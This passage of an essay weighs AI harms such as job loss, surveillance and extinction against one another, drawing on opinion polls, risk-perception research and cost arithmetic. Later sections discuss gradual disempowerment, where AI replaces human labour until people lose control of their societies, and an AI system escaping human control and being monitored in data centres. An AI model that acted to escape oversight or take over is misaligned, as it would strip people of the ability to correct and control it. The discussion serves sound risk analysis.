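Questions about what people expect from AI measure how likely they think a harm is, not how severe they think it would be. In June 2026, 71% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while only 5% expected more (Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago*). Pew also found that the rise was largest among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%. Most people probably don't look forward to having fewer jobs, since 52% in the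 same survey of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and only 9% were more excited than concerned (Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*).

A forced choice prevents people from calling every harm important. When asked whether economic disruption or AI falling out of human control worries them more, voters lean towards economic disruption, according to *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. The foundation gives no percentages for this result.

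Polls that ask for a single biggest concern can rank harms misleadingly because they ignore second choices. If everyone ranked job loss second, it would score 0%. In a poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job loss. Few people would call expensive electricity a graver harm than losing a career, so respondents may have chosen it because they thought it more likely to affect them.

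| What people had to judge | Survey | Jobs or the economy | AI out of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether they worry | Anthropic, late 2025 | 64% | 27% |
| How important it is for government | AP-NORC, September 2026 | About 80% | About 80% |
| What they expect | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 71% expect fewer jobs | – |
| Which of the two worries them more | Foundation for American Innovation, 2026 | Ahead | Behind |

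### Which warnings move people

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which messages about AI would make people take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a politician. They work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. They take extinction seriously and want the public to demand regulation, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction warnings to fail.

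On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. In each question, they chose the most and least compelling of four messages picked at random from a set of 18, which had three messages on each of six themes. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last.

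With only three messages per theme, one unpopular line about a chatbot therapist pulled down the mental health average. Without it, respondents would have picked mental health messages as the best about as often as the worst. A better warning about extinction might also score higher, although the theme came last or second to last in most groups. The ranking measures how persuasive the messages are, and a more persuasive message doesn't necessarily describe a more severe harm.

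Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They didn't test these explanations. The first doesn't fit their results very well, because weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death but ranked above existential risk. Unfamiliarity is a more convincing explanation, because people tend to judge an event as likely if they can easily think of examples (the availability heuristic). Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted by the Los Angeles Times, could picture self-driving trucks running up and down his local motorway all day, but his example of AI escaping control was the film *Terminator*.

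### Dread, unfamiliarity and large numbers

Older research on how people judge risk seems to predict the opposite result. *Perception of Risk* (1987), a review by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes studies in which he and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards. Two groups of features explained much of the pattern in the ratings. The first, dread, is highest for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The second, unfamiliarity, is highest for hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. Human extinction caused by AI would score high on both.

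In one of these studies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts ranked it 20th, because their rankings closely followed yearly deaths. The League's members knew that nuclear power killed few people in a normal year, but they were thinking about how bad a disaster could be, which a ranking by average deaths largely leaves out.

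Slovic also found that the more people dread a hazard, the more they want strict regulation of it. This finding fits the demand for human control in the AP-NORC poll, but not the low level of worry in Anthropic's survey. The simplest explanation is that many people think extinction from AI would be terrible but don't expect it to happen. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several surveys in which the public considers catastrophic AI risks unlikely. Job loss is less dreadful, but most people expect it and many know somebody it has happened to.

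People are also surprisingly insensitive to the number of victims. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked people how many lives a year a new treatment would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 if the disease killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 if it killed 290,000. Respondents therefore seemed to value saving 9,000 people from the rarer disease as much as saving 100,000 from the more common one, apparently because they were looking at the share of victims saved.

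This matters most for harms that affect many people slightly. The scores in the previous section are based on the assumption that a displaced worker loses 100 times as much as a user of the filtered chatbots, but that the filter affects 100 times as many people, so the total losses are equal. If someone's concern grows only with the square root of the number of victims, the job losses will seem ten times as bad as the filtering. A follower of Scanlon might defend ranking the job losses as worse, but not the answers in the grant study, where every victim stood to lose the same thing.

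### Do people see extinction as uniquely bad?

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber surveyed 2,507 people from the British and American public and from British student populations. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), they report that most people think humanity should prevent its own extinction. Participants then compared Parfit's three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers counted participants as finding extinction uniquely bad if they thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80%.

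Different groups saw different versions of the question. These are the results for the British public.

| Version | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills 80% of people, or everyone | 23% |
| It kills 80% of zebras, or all of them | 44% |
| It makes 80% of people infertile, or everyone, and kills nobody | 47% |
| As in the first version, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% |
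| As in the first version, but any survivors' descendants would have an extremely good future | 77% |

The participants outside the 23% may still have valued future generations. By the same arithmetic as for Parfit's 99% war, the last step, to extinction, is worse here only if the lost future counts for more than about 4.9 billion deaths. When the catastrophe made people infertile without killing anyone, the share who found extinction uniquely bad doubled. Participants in the first group were probably thinking mainly about the immediate deaths and suffering, as Schubert and colleagues conclude.

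But the reminder about long-term consequences persuaded only half of the participants. Whether a ranking ignores future people or counts them fully, it would therefore conflict with what much of the public thinks. The 77% suggests that many people care about how good the future would be, not only about whether humanity survives.

None of these participants compared extinction with job loss or surveillance. Few people are likely to think a million layoffs are worse than everyone dying, so rogue AI's low ranking in Anthropic's survey is poor evidence that the public considers extinction the less severe harm. To find out, a pollster would have to describe each harm exactly, ask how bad it would be if it happened, and ask separately how likely it is.

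### What public rankings are good for

Worry is a weak guide to how likely or how large a harm is, even among the people closest to it. About a fifth of the respondents who told Anthropic they worried about depending on AI for their thinking would feel significant disruption if it became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. People who use AI at work every day are also less worried about job loss than people who never use it (54% against 70%). Daily users may have learned what AI can't do, or optimists may be quicker to adopt it. Neither percentage measures how many jobs AI will displace.

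Public answers are much better evidence about what people will support. In Anthropic's survey, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Job loss was the most common fear, but of eight areas where the government could act, privacy got the most support, at 56%. An official who inferred policy preferences from people's fears could easily put too little effort into limiting surveillance.

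Support can also be broad but shallow. In a March 2026 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 66% were extremely or very concerned about AI, compared with 86% about inflation and 73% about unemployment. Many voters who favour tighter control of AI will choose a candidate for other reasons, so politicians can often safely ignore them. That affects how a government is likely to respond to a harm, but not how severe the harm is.

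### Should those who bear a harm set its weight?

A union organiser knows better than a pollster or an economist what she would lose under constant face recognition. Human rights assessors accept this when they judge severity from the point of view of the people affected. It also seems unfair to let the company that profits from the cameras decide how much her loss counts. Slovic similarly thought experts often left out things the public had good reason to care about, such as whether people had chosen a risk.

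Ordinary polls mostly reach people who don't bear the harm, so they don't provide the evidence this argument requires. The United States has about 270 million adults. If all 500,000 creators in case 2 were among them, a sample of 2,140 would include about four. Their answers would barely affect the overall result, and the same is true of dissidents under surveillance. A pollster who wants to know how much these groups lose has to interview them separately.

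Groups asked separately about their own losses have no common scale. An illustrator and a dissident may both rate their loss 9 out of 10, but nobody can tell whether the two losses are equally severe. If the ratings determine who gets help, both also have a reason to exaggerate. People also underestimate losses they have stopped noticing or, under censorship, never knew about.

A reasonable compromise is to divide the work. People who suffer a harm should describe what it does to them, including losses that an outsider would miss. A larger group of randomly chosen members of the public could then study all five descriptions and decide how much weight to give to large individual losses, the number of people affected and whether the harm can be undone. Researchers would estimate how likely each harm is and how many people it would affect. This wouldn't remove insensitivity to large numbers,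 but the organisers could test for it by giving half the group a version with ten times as many victims and checking whether the two halves' answers differ.

Extinction fits this scheme badly. It would kill everyone alive, so there is no separate group of victims to consult, and people who might have lived later can't be consulted. Consent is also harder to obtain than for most risks. An adult may accept a 1% chance of her own death in exchange for the benefits of AI, but a majority that did the same would also be accepting that risk for neighbours who had refused and children too young to be asked.

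## From a severity ranking to decisions about effort

Extinction is the most severe of the five harms, but the next dollar may do more good elsewhere, as with the dam and the road junction in the opening example. Let $E_i(x_i)$ be the expected harm that remains from danger $i$ after someone has spent $x_i$ on preventing it. The next dollar should go wherever

$$-\frac{dE_i}{dx_i}$$

is largest, which means wherever it removes the most expected harm. A harm's total size doesn't appear in this rule. It still matters indirectly, because removing a thousandth of an enormous harm can do more good than removing all of a small one.

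### One budget, two uses

How much good spending does depends heavily on its assumed effect, as an invented example shows. A government can spend $1 billion on safety research that lowers the chance of extinction in case 5 by 0.001 percentage points, from 1% to 0.999%, which prevents 82,000 expected deaths. Or it can spend the money on a programme that spares 100,000 workers the displacement in case 1, which saves them $10 billion. At $10 million per death, that equals preventing 1,000 deaths, so the research does 82 times as much good.

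| Cut in extinction risk, percentage points | Expected deaths prevented | Better use of the $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 82,000 | Research |
| 0.0001 | 8,200 | Research |
| 0.000012 | About 1,000 | Equal |
| 0.00001 | 820 | Workers |
| 0.000001 | 82 | Workers |

Nobody has measured what a billion dollars of safety research achieves, and the top row is optimistic. If the research has a one in 100 chance of working as well as that row assumes and otherwise does nothing, it prevents 820 expected deaths, and the money should go to the workers. Jones's baseline assumptions imply about 900 for the first $1 billion, nearly a tie. The programme for workers may also disappoint. If it works for only one worker in ten, it equals preventing 100 deaths, and research is again the better choice in every row but the last. The better use of the money changes with these assumptions, even though extinction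 is by far the more severe harm in every case.

The best choice may also be to split the money. Suppose the first $500 million of research achieves nearly all of the possible risk reduction, because it pays for all the good researchers available, and the second $500 million lowers the risk by only another 0.000005 percentage points, preventing 410 expected deaths. Spending the second $500 million on workers instead would spare 50,000 of them from job loss, which is equivalent to preventing 500 deaths, so that half should go to the workers.

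People who refuse to add up tiny risks might choose to help the workers even in the top row. The research lowers each person's chance of dying by one in 100,000, worth about $100 at the American value of a statistical life, while each worker avoids a loss of $100,000. But a government that turned down a thousand such projects one at a time would leave the whole 1% risk in place.

### Who can act

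Few people face this choice. A judge in a copyright case can order a developer to pay an author, but can't spend the money on preventing pandemics. A labour ministry can pay for retraining or top up the wages of people who had to take worse jobs. It can't make AI models safer, so ranking extinction first doesn't change its work. An AI laboratory can delay a release or refuse to sell software to a secret police force, but it doesn't set unemployment benefits. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues expected sensible precautions to reduce all 24 risks, but a funder would also need to know who could take each precaution and what it would cost.

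Parliaments, treasuries and large charities are the main bodies that can move effort from one harm to another. They are often short of time rather than money, since a minister can get only a few bills passed in a year.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics think that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 Nature editorial's call to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects other versions of the claim. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees the warnings as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. David Thorstad argues that companies use them to look responsible and politicians use them to hide their failure to deal with present problems. Frederike Kaltheuner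 of Human Rights Watch would rather focus on known problems such as misinformation and lost privacy. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that people in rich countries who fear future suffering may overlook suffering that already exists elsewhere.

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, examine the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They break it into four supposed effects of such talk: it increases hype and investment, gives technology executives more influence, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future risks. They ask whether each effect has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion,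 but the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. AI ethics groups continued to get funding. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim is largely unsupported, although they accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

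Their evidence doesn't show what would have happened without the talk of extinction. Funding for AI ethics could rise by 10% and still be lower than it would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction. Experiments with a control group avoid this problem. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, with 10,800 participants in total.

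#### Three experiments

Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants for their experiments through Prolific, an online survey platform, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics.

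Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be if they occurred. The first experiment asked only about capability. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so they asked about each separately in the second experiment and about all three in the last.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. The P-value is the chance of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. About three would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if all were false, so they adjusted the P-values upwards.

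| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
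| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risks and did not consistently make them less worried about immediate ones. The exception was the second experiment, where worry about immediate risks fell by 0.42 points, narrowly missing significance at the 5% level. That fall was probably chance, since the larger third experiment found a slight rise. But the third experiment differed from the second in having no British participants and in asking everyone to rate every statement, rather than one randomly chosen statement of each kind.

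In the third experiment, participants thought immediate risks were much more likely than existential ones but rated their impact about the same. Impact is close to severity as defined here, but the similar ratings are weak evidence that people consider the two equally severe, because a ten-point scale leaves little room to show a large difference. For example, someone who rates biased hiring software an 8 can rate human extinction only two points higher.

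#### What the experiments leave open

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments can't show the effect of years of such coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result also leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, research funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

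Institutions may well behave differently from individuals. A person can worry about both deepfakes and extinction, but a parliamentary committee that holds 20 hearings a year and gives five to extinction has 15 left for everything else. Present harms get fewer hearings unless the committee adds extra ones for extinction, which it might. Researchers could test this by counting hearings and grants before and after an event such as Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and comparing the counts with those in countries where the summit got little attention.

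The claim that talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms looks wrong so far, and the same claim about lawmakers and funders is untested. Even if it is true of them, moving five hearings from present harms to extinction is a bad decision only if those hearings would have prevented more harm by staying on present harms.

### When one harm leads to another

Some of the harms may lead to others, although the distraction dispute treats them as rivals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that replacing human labour could eventually cause people to lose control over their societies, even if no AI system ever rebels.

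People influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. They also have influence because companies and governments need them. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so companies have to make what people want. Governments need people to pay taxes and soldiers to obey orders.

AI could weaken both kinds of influence. Companies that let AI make decisions would outcompete those that wait for human approval, so wages would shrink as a share of the economy and workers would have less power as consumers. Governments would then get most of their revenue from AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues expect these governments to become more like oil-funded states, with less reason to listen to their citizens. AI surveillance could stop protests before they had any effect, and automated police wouldn't refuse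 orders. Paying everyone an income from taxes on AI would help with poverty, but it would also make citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but no longer decide much. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities, which could end in extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a similar route in a flowchart, from widespread AI use to lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues more broadly that AI's present harms can make other existential risks worse.

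Even a very weak link of this kind would matter. If the layoffs in case 1 raised the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, the extra 82,000 expected deaths would be equivalent to $820 billion, eight times the lost earnings. But nobody can measure an effect that small, so anyone could move a favourite harm up the ranking by claiming one. The argument also requires AI to replace most human work, and a million workers are less than 1% of the American workforce. It is therefore a reason to worry about the worst version of job loss, but it barely applies to case 1.

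#### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. In these scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, but people have historically organised against technologies they feared. Expectations alone can change events, as when customers wrongly believe their bank is failing, withdraw their money and make it fail. Jedlička thinks the largest disruptions could come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but a violent conflict over AI could also end badly.

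*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will keep the right to vote and can use it to regulate AI and redistribute the gains to displaced workers. Norway supports this argument, since it has earned enormous sums from oil and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less as officials rely on AI to write laws and to find out what the law is.

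Another hope is that AI will make the economy so large that supporting humanity takes only a tiny share of it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) answers that people would still need land, food and energy, and that AI systems might want the same resources. It accepts that people who had lost their economic leverage would be safe if laws remained binding. Pensioners offer some reason for optimism, because they still get paid after they stop working. But they also vote, and the workers who support them expect to need pensions themselves. Nobody knows whether such protections would last if hardly anyone worked.

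### When preventing one harm makes another worse

In 2019 Nick Bostrom argued that preventing catastrophe might require surveillance far beyond anything in case 3. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become much better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. His definition of devastation, quoted in *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, is much broader than extinction. It includes any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

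Suppose anyone could make a devastating virus at home, and one person in a million wanted to. That is 8,200 people worldwide, and police would have to stop practically all of them in time. Bostrom imagined a system in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. Software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers watch the footage and decide whether to intervene. He calculated that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP. He also warned that the system could help despots stay in power, and he didn't claim that its benefits outweigh its dangers.

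*On the vulnerable world hypothesis* doubts that many people want to cause a global catastrophe. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that governments can steer research away from the dangerous ones. He also thinks repression creates some of the people it is supposed to stop. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence, but the effect would matter if it were real. Surveillance that stops 99% of the 8,200 leaves 82. If repression also makes such people ten times as common, 820 are left, and one of them might be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

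Bostrom's system might catch a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a virus, but it would do nothing about an AI system that escapes human control. Inspectors would instead have to monitor data centres and the AI systems running in them, which is far less intrusive than filming 8.2 billion people.

Surveillance could increase existential risk by removing the threat of protest, which Kulveit and colleagues think keeps governments responsive. Suppose worldwide surveillance cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.5% but raised the chance of a permanent tyranny by one percentage point. Anyone who thinks such a tyranny is more than half as bad as extinction should reject the surveillance, even without counting its everyday harms.

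### Measures that reduce several harms

Other measures avoid this trade-off. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions. Human oversight of arrests would catch some false matches by face recognition software and keep people in the police who can refuse an order. The same requirement for weapons would limit what an uncontrolled AI system could do. They also suggest taxing AI revenue and using some of the proceeds to subsidise human work in important sectors, which would help displaced workers and preserve some of their influence. Requiring developers to keep records of their training data could help authors prove copying and help inspectors find material about weapons.

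A funder who looks for the best measure against each harm separately can easily miss measures that reduce more than one. For example, a $1 billion measure might lower the chance of extinction by 0.000007 percentage points and spare 60,000 workers. It would prevent about 570 expected deaths, fewer than the 900 from safety research on Jones's assumptions, and help fewer workers than the 100,000 in the earlier programme. But together its two effects would equal preventing about 1,170 deaths, more than either of the others.

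Kulveit and colleagues warn that limits on AI often reduce its economic value, and that the greater the loss, the harder companies will try to get round them. A country that adopts limits alone may fall behind those that don't, so the limits depend on international agreement. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps.
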